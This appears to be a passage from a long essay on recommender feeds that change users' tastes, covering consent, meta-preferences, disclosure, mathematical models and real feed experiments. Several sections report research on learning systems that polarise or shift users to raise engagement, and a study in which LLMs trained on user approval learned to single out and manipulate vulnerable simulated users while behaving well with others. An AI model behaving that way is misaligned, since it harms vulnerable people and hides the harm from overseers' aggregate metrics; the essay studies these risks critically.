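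A user's consent looks stronger if she stays with the ranked feed when she could switch to another. TikTok has offered an opt-out from its personalised feed. The legal scholar Nita Farahany welcomed this but argued that companies should also have to assess and disclose undue influence (Document Journal, 2023). David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea.

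Switching feeds is far easier than jumping into the sea, and Mara would keep her account and her friends. If she knows about the other feed, can find the setting and doesn't have to change it again every morning, staying is decent evidence that she prefers the ranked feed. It doesn't mean she accepts everything about it. A tenant who could move out but stays hasn't agreed to let the landlord read her mail. If the diet videos keep Mara from switching, the company can't use her staying to excuse them.

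Consent to future changes in taste is stranger, because the person who agrees may not be much like the person who lives with the result. Philosophers call a choice transformative if it will change what someone cares about in ways they can't fully foresee, as having a child often does. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald examine Farbod Akhlaghi's claim that people have a right to make such choices and find out for themselves who they become. Whether or not that right exists, people often validly agree to unpredictable changes. Mara could therefore agree to a feed that might change her tastes, perhaps within limits like those in *Constructive Alignment*, but she would have to know that she was agreeing to this.

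The company also can't get a user's consent by waiting until she has changed and then asking whether she minds. If the feed made her want to be thin, it may also have made her glad to want it. Her approval might count as forgiveness or as permission to continue, but it can't count as consent to what the feed has already done.

### Children and adults in distress

Children's consent is weaker. A ten-year-old can choose between two cartoons, but she can't judge how a year of recommendations might change her. Her tastes are still forming, so she has fewer settled aims to judge a change against. A fifteen-year-old may understand that software picks her videos but not foresee how they could affect the way she sees her body. Parents can agree to some things on a child's behalf, but we normally expect them to use that power for the child's benefit.

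Adults in distress can usually still decide what to watch. Someone who puts on a sitcom after a break-up knows what she is doing. But what she accepts at one in the morning is weaker evidence of what she really agrees to, especially if she accepts it because she is upset. A company whose software infers that she is upset can hardly claim not to know this.

People can sometimes make up for this by deciding in advance. Douglas imagines a patient who agrees, while competent, that a doctor may restrain and sedate him if he becomes delirious. Although Mara is never delirious, she might similarly ask the app on a calm Sunday afternoon not to show her diet videos after 11 p.m. The company should give that request more weight than whatever she taps at midnight. She can withdraw it the next afternoon.

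### What people want to want

A feed that gave Mara a love of jazz might have changed her as much as the diet videos did, and in the same way, yet she might be delighted. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that knowing what caused a change isn't enough to tell whether it is welcome, so the system also has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

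People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and be unhappy about that. People also have preferences about their future tastes. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to like them. A recommender that kept steering them away from mushrooms would give them what they want now but keep them stuck with a dislike they would rather lose. People also care how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to come to love opera by taking a course, but not because an app kept playing it to them.

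Ashton and Franklin propose preference-change consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. A user wrongly listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could correct the error, and the system could then treat the viewing behind that inference as an anomaly.

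Probably nobody can predict how one diet video will affect Mara, and few people would answer a question before every video.

A more practical system would ask about the general direction. It might tell her that she watched 60 videos about weight this month and ask whether she wants more or fewer.

Research offers designers limited help with using people's stated preferences. News apps commonly let readers declare their interests, but *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found no research papers on news recommendation that used such declarations as a signal. The team built its own solution, which ranks articles once by declared topics and once by clicks, then merges the two lists. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) adds that little is known about how people weigh their values against one another. Brown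 cites psychologists who argue that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them.

A deeper difficulty, which Ashton and Franklin admit, is that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy them. Suppose Mara's feed follows the diet videos with videos about self-discipline. She comes to admire people who skip meals, and when the app asks whether she is happy to want to be thinner, she says yes. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. How easily a recommender could change meta-preferences is an open question.

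If the company went by what Mara said when she joined, before the feed had much chance to influence her, it would hold a woman of 25 to what she wanted at 16. It could instead ask whether she approves of how her meta-preferences changed, though the feed might have shaped that attitude too. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a test that helps a little. An act is "in equilibrium" if the person would still want to do it just as much after learning what caused them to want it. If Mara saw how her viewing record had produced a month of diet videos and still wanted to diet, we would have better grounds for thinking the wish is hers, but not proof, because the feed may have influenced how she judges the record.

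### Whether disclosure cures the wrong

Susser and colleagues believe that manipulation has to be hidden. If they are right, a company could stop manipulating people by making sure they understand what it is doing. A short notice may not be enough. Klenk cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly change their decisions. Some of them may have been content with the advertisement, so this doesn't show that the notice failed. But a user who knows that worry keeps her watching may still worry. Klenk also fears that if victims can undo manipulation by paying attention, we will end up educating victims instead of disciplining manipulators.

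Wang goes further in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) and argues that disclosure can itself manipulate people. His example is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Klenk reconstructs his argument in four steps.

1. The public information about the score tells people which behaviour it rewards, such as paying bills on time.
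2. People start to follow these rules and come to see them as natural and necessary.
3. They stop asking whether the scoring system is arbitrary or unfair.
4. Lenders profit from these well-behaved borrowers, so the disclosure exploits people's weaknesses for the lenders' benefit.

Similarly, if the company explains that its feed ranks videos by "relevance to you", Mara may start to treat the ranking as a fact about herself and stop asking why viewing time should count as relevance.

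Ulrik Franke agrees that disclosure can be manipulative but thinks people may reasonably differ about how much this matters. Wang replies that the question is political as well as personal, because a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to. He points out that slavery would have been unjust even if American slaves had been happy, as some accounts claimed. He also warns that companies can use selective openness to soothe the public and avoid regulation.

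Klenk accepts Wang's conclusion but not his argument. People follow norms all the time, and this is no more a weakness than being sociable is. Paying bills on time is also good advice. If the scoring system is unfair, it would be just as unfair if nobody explained it, so Klenk blames the system rather than the disclosure. This last point is a little hasty, since an explanation that reassures people could help an unfair system survive. Klenk replies that nobody has shown that it does.

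In Klenk's view, disclosure is manipulative when a company chooses how to explain something without aiming to show people what reasons they have. Whether an explanatory video is manipulative therefore depends on whether the company made it to help people understand or to win favour with them. A regulator can't tell which from watching the video, and would do better to test whether viewers understood it.

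Franke (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty*, worries instead that officials who try to protect people's "real" or "higher" selves may impose their own ideas of how to live. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replies that one can show people reasons without telling them what to want. He adds that manipulative disclosure may still be permissible, for example if it informs people well despite the company's motives. Anyone who wants to ban it therefore needs a further moral argument.

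The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which is directed at the people the system affects. An auditor could discover that anxious users watch diet videos for longer, which Mara could never learn from her own screen. That discovery might lead to a change in the formula, but it wouldn't mean that Mara had consented.

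### Six practices compared

The following verdicts assume that the user is an adult who has agreed only to ordinary terms of service.

| Practice | Reasoning | Do the theories agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A chronological feed | The user can easily understand the order and largely controls it by choosing whom to follow. | Mostly agree: no violation |
| Recommendations labelled "because you watched" | A true label tells the user one cause of the recommendation, so she can take it into account. | Mostly agree: no violation, if the label is honest |
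| Autoplay | It relies on the user doing nothing, but she can see it happening and stop it. | Split |
| Repeated diet videos for an anxious user | Worry may keep her watching whether or not she has any reason to lose weight. | Split until the company knows, then closer |
| Timing items to an inferred low mood | The company uses a weakness that she may not know it has detected. | Mostly agree: a violation, if it does this to exploit her |
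| Secretly boosting one political side | The company deliberately hides a choice that affects what she believes about public matters. | Mostly agree that it is wrong, split on why |

The chronological feed still steers people. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, catalogue 87 ways of nudging people, including the order of a list. This feed is acceptable because its rule is simple and ignores the user's weaknesses, though Klenk would still ask why the company chose it.

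A label such as "because you watched" can be true and still mislead by leaving out why a video is at the top of the feed. Perhaps Mara did watch a similar video, but the new one is at the top because people like her tend to watch it to the end.

These theorists would judge autoplay differently because each focuses on a different part of it. Klenk would call it manipulative if its function is to keep people watching by whatever means work. Susser and colleagues would find it harder to condemn, since nothing about the next video is hidden. For Douglas, one extra video is probably trivial, but two extra hours every night might not be. A company could avoid most of this dispute by leaving autoplay off by default, because a user's choice to turn it on is much better evidence of consent than her failure to turn it off.

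With the diet videos, the disagreement is mainly about fault. Graff could call the company negligent from the start. Under theories that require an intention to exploit or mislead, the company would not be at fault at least until managers learned of the pattern and decided to profit from it.

The clearest case of a violation is timing something like an expensive diet plan to reach users when their mood is low. The timing is deliberate and hidden, and it reaches people when their consent is weakest. The same timing may be justified if the company shows a helpline number instead, but it should still tell people that it infers their moods and let them refuse.

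Explaining why political boosting is wrong is harder than condemning it. If every post the company promotes is honest and well argued, and Mara changes her vote after thinking carefully about the posts, she has responded to reasons, so Douglas's right may not cover her case. Susser and colleagues would need to identify a weakness that the company exploited, such as a tendency to assume that most people hold the views she sees often. Gibert could appeal to deception if the company had claimed to be even-handed.

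*Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* suggests a simpler explanation, arguing that algorithmic systems can wrong people by withholding information they are owed or by creating circumstances they can't reasonably endorse. Mara can't judge how much the missing arguments matter unless she knows that someone has slanted the selection. She would have no grounds for complaint if she saw the same posts in the same order in a political party's own app that she had downloaded.

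## Mathematical models of feeds that change their users

Mathematical models can explain why software rewarded for engagement might change its users, even though nobody designed it to. They can't show whether the diet videos gave Mara a new interest or only appealed to one she already had, and neither can her viewing log.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose a feed can show Mara one of two items in each round, and its reward is the number of clicks. Item Y gets 0.6 clicks a round on average. Item X gets only 0.4 for the first two rounds, but by then it has shifted her taste, and it gets 0.9 in every round after that.

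| Rounds counted | Total from Y | Total from X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that looks only one round ahead picks Y every round because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. A system that plans at least four rounds ahead chooses X. It needs enough data to predict that people who see X early will click more later, but it doesn't need a concept of Mara's taste.

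Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of this. They consider a user whose preferences can change irreversibly from one of two possible sets to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do better by causing the change. Mara's case meets this condition, because 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

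Making the system look less far ahead only partly solves the problem. If the system happens to show Mara item X twice in random trials, her taste shifts anyway, and even a system that looks one round ahead will switch to X once its predictions reflect that shift. A short horizon can also make things worse by favoring clickbait, which earns a click today but loses the platform some trust tomorrow. A system that looks only at today ignores that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

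In the example, the feed has an incentive to change Mara and a way to do it. But the numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that any real feed is in this position, and a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it. The example also doesn't show that Mara has grounds for complaint, because the clicks would be the same whether item X was a series of fasting videos or string quartets.

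### User tampering

Systems that plan ahead usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that such a recommender can learn to influence people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. They call this *user tampering*.

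The argument starts with a type of causal diagram that researchers use to look for incentives. Designers want the system to earn its reward through the clicks it records, but the diagram also contains a path through the user's interests, which the system can't observe.

The diagram has to include these hidden interests because the record of clicks doesn't fully explain what people do. For example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because he noticed his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

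Kasirzadeh and Evans say that tampering is *learnable* if the system could increase its reward by influencing users' interests. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's interests. We can apply this definition without finding an intention in the software, but it is morally neutral. A language app would also be tampering with its users if it started with dull vocabulary drills because learners who have done them get more out of the later lessons.

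A simulation tested whether a system would exploit tampering. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. One of the five simulated users, "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two types. When users on the left or right see a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies a research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more polarised.

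The trained system treated left-leaning users in three stages. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed them centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. Right-leaning users got the reverse. The centrist user got mostly centrist posts, because the rules of the simulation gave the system no way to polarise that user.

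To see why the middle stage occurs, suppose that seven right-wing posts are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to 75%. The system loses 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks by showing them in place of left-wing posts. It then gets an extra 0.35 clicks from each left-wing post, so it makes up the loss after six posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a learning method that provably converges on the best strategy, so their result follows almost directly from their rule about polarisation. If provoking people increases rewards, a good enough learner will provoke them. Whether provocation increases rewards on a real platform is a separate question, and even in the simulation the gain was small. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had received the most clicks per post, achieved similar rewards.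 In this setting, a company could therefore avoid deliberate tampering with little loss of reward, but it would have to choose to, because repeated retraining led the system back to much the same strategy.

### Drift without a plan

A feed can also change its users when its algorithm doesn't plan ahead. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a loop in which the system shows an item, the user's response changes their interest in it, and the new interest affects their next response. The paper calls the loop *degenerate* if the user's interest can move arbitrarily far from where it began.

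In the simplest version, a user's interest in an item follows this rule each time they see it:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Here b is a constant push, and k determines whether existing interest speeds up or slows its own growth. Suppose b is zero and Mara's interest in diet videos starts at 1. If k is 0.1, her interest reaches about 2.6 after ten viewings and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, she is getting bored, and her interest falls to about 0.35 after ten viewings.

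Jiang and co-authors also prove a result for users whose responses involve some chance. They assume that each viewing can change Mara's interest only by a limited amount, and that on average it raises her interest when it is already high enough and lowers it when it is low enough. If the system keeps showing her the item for ever, her interest is certain to drift away in one direction or the other and never return. Jiang and co-authors call these conditions mild, but the conditions exclude anyone who eventually tires of a subject. Because nobody uses a feed for ever, the speed of the drift also matters more in practice than where it ends up.

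In a simulation of how fast a user's interests drift, the user saw five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly caused faster drift than two common algorithms that had to learn them, so better predictions might make the problem worse. A random feed caused the slowest drift, but it still changed the user. Constantly adding new items slowed the drift for every recommender and stopped it for some, but not for those that knew the user's interests perfectly.

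The company therefore can't clear itself just by proving that its system never plans ahead. But Mara can't prove her case with this model either, because nobody knows whether her k is positive. Studying this drift in real people would require a good way to measure their interests, which are hidden, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

Users may also resist a feed's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their initial preferences. Mara, for example, might scroll past a diet video she is curious about to keep her tastes from changing. If they then hardly changed, that might be because of her effort rather than the company's restraint.

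### Impulses and considered wishes

A feed can serve people badly even if their tastes never change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. A well-meaning host refills the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and gives up W, the value of doing something else, for every item watched. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the considered self wants. They call p the content's "moreishness". On average, this gives:

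items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted on reflection. The second covers the extra items watched on impulse, which take up time and provide no benefit. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so Mara's considered self wants five items on average.

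| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net value to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

The company can see how many items Mara watches but not how much she values them. As the content becomes more moreish, her sessions get longer and the company concludes that she likes the feed more and more, until she deletes the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when only p varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero, so Mara would be no better off than if she had never opened the app.

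The company in this model wants its users to be happy but mistakes watching for enjoyment. If nothing in the feed is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement still gives people nearly as much value as possible. When the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a long series of tutorials does when it could have been one short video. The company could look for these problems by surveying people after sessions of different lengths.

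This model gives a mathematical form to Noggle's idea that a person can act against their own judgment of what would be best. But it rests on the philosophical assumption that the considered self's wishes are the person's real ones, which viewing data can't confirm. The model also describes a company that makes an honest mistake. If surveys showed that long sessions left people worse off and the company carried on as before, it could no longer claim to have misread them.

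### Estimating and penalising a shift

Before releasing a new ranking, a company could try to predict how it would change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) and test it on simulated users.

One method first trains a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model infers users' preferences from these choices and predicts how those preferences would develop under a different ranking. The method then compares the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes the designers are willing to trust. The two baselines tested are the preferences a user started with and the preferences the user would have developed with a feed that picks items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

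To measure how far a user has moved from a baseline, they ask how engaging the same items would have been to someone with the safe preferences:

distance = sum over rounds of (engagement with actual preferences − engagement with safe preferences)

If the company shows Mara item X for ten rounds, she clicks 8.0 times. With her original taste she would have clicked 4.0 times, so her taste has moved a distance of 4.0. The distance for item Y is zero.

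Finally, they train a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which rate its recommendations by the user's actual preferences, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have had with a random feed. This penalises a system that gets engagement only by changing its users.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
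| Looks one round ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one round ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but with items that its users would not have valued before it changed them. The penalty fixed most of this problem, but it also cut that system's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't.

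These scores rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would never know. When the researchers used the model's estimates instead, one system without the penalty scored 7.17, although its true score was 3.36. Ranking the systems by their estimated scores still gave the correct order. The method may therefore work better for comparing how much two feeds change people than for measuring how much either one does.

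The simulation was also designed to favour manipulation. Its users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, and some preferences made them more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence happens in practice.

### Why the baseline is a moral choice

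In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that anyone who says a system influenced a person has to say relative to what. The answer can change which item the company ought to show.

Suppose we score each of Mara's two items by adding the clicks it would get over ten rounds under her actual taste, her original taste, and the taste she would have had on another feed. If that other feed is chronological and never shows X, her taste would have stayed the same. X then scores 8.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 16.0 and Y scores 18.0, so the company should show Y.

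If the other feed is instead a random one that happens to alternate between the two items, Mara would have seen X twice by the end of the fourth round, and her taste would have shifted anyway. X now scores 8.0 + 4.0 + 7.0 = 19.0 while Y still scores 18.0, so the company should show X, even though Mara and the videos are the same in both calculations.

A random feed isn't neutral, because if half the videos on the platform are about dieting, it will show Mara many of them. Ashton and Franklin also object that this baseline ignores whether people welcome a change. A chronological feed depends on whom she follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. Her initial preferences aren't a neutral baseline either, since people's tastes change anyway. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which influences on Mara are acceptable, and more data about her clicks won't settle that.

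If Mara's complaint is about a right, we could instead compare what the company did with what it owed her. A lifeguard who reads a novel while someone drowns can't defend himself by saying that the swimmer would also have drowned on an unguarded beach. If the company promised Mara a feed of posts from her friends, that feed is a better baseline than a random one. But this baseline depends on her rights, so we can't then use the calculation to work out what those rights are.

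The 2024 paper uses an example to show why mathematics alone can't settle which of a user's preferences a system should follow. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, and rates the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead, while one that follows his initial preferences won't. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the second system learned his preferences, that system will keep him one, and pull him back if he changes his mind.

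Most people will side with the original Bob. But if the same numbers described a child who hates practising the violin and comes to love it, many of us would side with the later child.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and finds that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious. One cautious rule allows only what every possible version of the person would like at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* criticises this rule as too conservative and suggests, among other things, limiting how much conflict a system creates between someone's passing wants and their deeper commitments. This might protect Mara if the videos set her wish to be thin against her wish to enjoy meals with friends, but someone would still have to decide how much conflict is too much.

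### Recommenders built on language models

Most of these papers predate recommenders that use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Deldjoo and colleagues thought that these newer systems could either narrow or help widen what people see. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes a design meant to widen it. A language model filters out categories the user has seen too often, and reinforcement learning then picks the individual items. The variety might slow the kind of drift Jiang and his co-authors studied. But the system also plans ahead to sustain engagement, so it could still increase engagement by changing the user.

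Language models may add a new source of error. *EchoTrace* (2026) warns that they can infer strong preferences from little evidence, and that these mistakes may build up as recommendations and users' responses to them go back into training. For example, after Mara watches one diet video, a model might describe her as committed to losing weight. The feed would then show her more diet videos, and her clicks would seem to confirm the description.

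Researchers also use language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users personas, memories and the ability to reflect, then compares newer and older recommenders over repeated rounds. These users can behave in more varied ways than users modeled by a formula with a single k. But a simulated user's growing interest in dieting isn't evidence that Mara's interest would grow.

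*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a trial of one such system on a real platform, in which written descriptions of users' interests helped to choose what they saw for more than 30 days. Watch time rose by 0.04%. The paper counts it as a success that the system turned chance discoveries into "sustained, long-term interests". Watch time could rise whether the system better served interests people already had or shifted their preferences by creating new ones.

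A lasting change in someone's feed is just as ambiguous. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary boost to one kind of content can permanently alter a feed. If the system had underestimated a user's interest in that content, it rarely showed it and so collected little data on that interest. The boost provides better data, and the system keeps showing more of the content afterwards, though the user's taste may never have changed. The company could give the same explanation for Mara's diet videos.

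*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that there is still little evidence from real people on how personalised language models affect them over time. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), current reinforcement learning for language models uses people's immediate preferences and doesn't penalise a long-term decline in those preferences. The paper proposes measuring such effects and including them in training.

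An average across all users could hide the manipulation of a few. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. The study tested chatbots rather than feeds, but if a feed learned to do the same, the company's overall satisfaction figures might look excellent, and the company could not use them to dismiss a complaint from one of the vulnerable users.

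## Experiments that changed real people's feeds

Researchers can assume in a model that each diet video makes Mara want another, but they need an experiment to test whether feeds affect real people this way. They randomly divide users into groups, change what one group sees, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, the feed is the most likely cause of any difference too large to be due to chance.

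Papers on these experiments often report effect sizes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people already differ. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 54% of it. Effects of feeds on attitudes tend to be about this size or smaller.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook spent a week testing whether emotions spread through its feed, without asking the 689,003 users involved to take part (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). For some users, the software left out some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for others, some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the user loaded the feed, though it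 stayed on the friend's own page. The control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues point out that on a site as large as Facebook, even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

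People's posts are only a rough guide to how they feel. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep her good news to herself out of tact, which would be a response to a reason.

A month after the paper appeared, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* to criticism of the paper's claim that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. He explained that Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. American federal policy usually calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow it. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with those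 principles.

Critics could be objecting that Facebook experimented on people without permission, or that it tampered with their moods. The two complaints differ on whether Facebook wronged the control groups. It hid posts from them too, so the first complaint applies to them, but the second does not.

The size of the effect doesn't affect the complaint about permission, since a person can be wronged without being harmed. It matters more to the complaint about moods, because Douglas's right covers only significant changes to a person's mind, and a change of one word in a thousand for a week is probably not significant. Noggle's 1996 account may fit better, since it includes attempts to manipulate, and hiding friends' good news gives a person a falsely gloomy picture of those friends' lives. But the researchers were testing whether the feed would affect moods and weren't hoping to make anyone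 sad.

Facebook could argue that it always leaves posts out, because people's friends write more than anyone could read, and that it constantly tests new ways of choosing which posts to show. An ordinary change to the ranking might have made people just as gloomy by accident, and nobody would have asked for their consent. This is a fair point, but it could also be a reason to scrutinise ordinary changes more. In this experiment, Facebook selected posts for their emotional content, so it can't say that an effect on emotions was unexpected.

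### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta ran a much larger test of the ranking itself during the 2020 American election. They gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual one (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook, and a similar number on Instagram.

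People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

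In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the team concluded from its first results that algorithms strongly influence what happens on the platforms, but that changing them did not sway participants' attitudes. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta has cited this research as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

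That is a lot to conclude from a null result. The experiment could reliably detect effects on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. By one estimate, affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over the 40 years to 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year. If the two scales are comparable, the feed could have added a typical year's growth without the researchers detecting it. Participants also answered the questions after only about six weeks on average, and their friends' feeds stayed the same.

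The usual feed, which served as the comparison, also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who had not reported these changes, found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. In separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds, though they admit that the dates don't match exactly and that the two teams measured untrustworthiness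 differently.

This criticism applies more directly to what people saw than to what they came to think. But if Meta had temporarily made its ranked feed calmer, we would learn less about the effects of its ordinary ranking by comparing that feed with a chronological one. Outsiders can't tell how much less, because they don't know exactly when most of the changes took effect.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

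Other researchers have since changed feeds without the platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered posts on X before the user saw them. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four.

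After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with these posts moved much further down, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, others saw 23% more of them. Everyone rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that people who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The true effects could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than four degrees. Short surveys in the feed also measured changes of about five points out of 100 in anger and four in sadness, but these effects were no longer detectable by the end of the study. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on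 how often people reposted or liked things, or on how long they stayed.

Most participants, 74.2%, said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". The experiment is therefore a good example of hidden influence on political feelings. The researchers didn't necessarily manipulate anyone, since participants had agreed to join a study that might change their feeds, but a company that made the same changes without asking users could not use that defence.

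In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether better rankings could have lasting effects. For about six months around the 2024 election, they altered what 9,386 consenting people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the usual feeds with five alternatives. One ranked posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity higher, and insults and moral outrage lower. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

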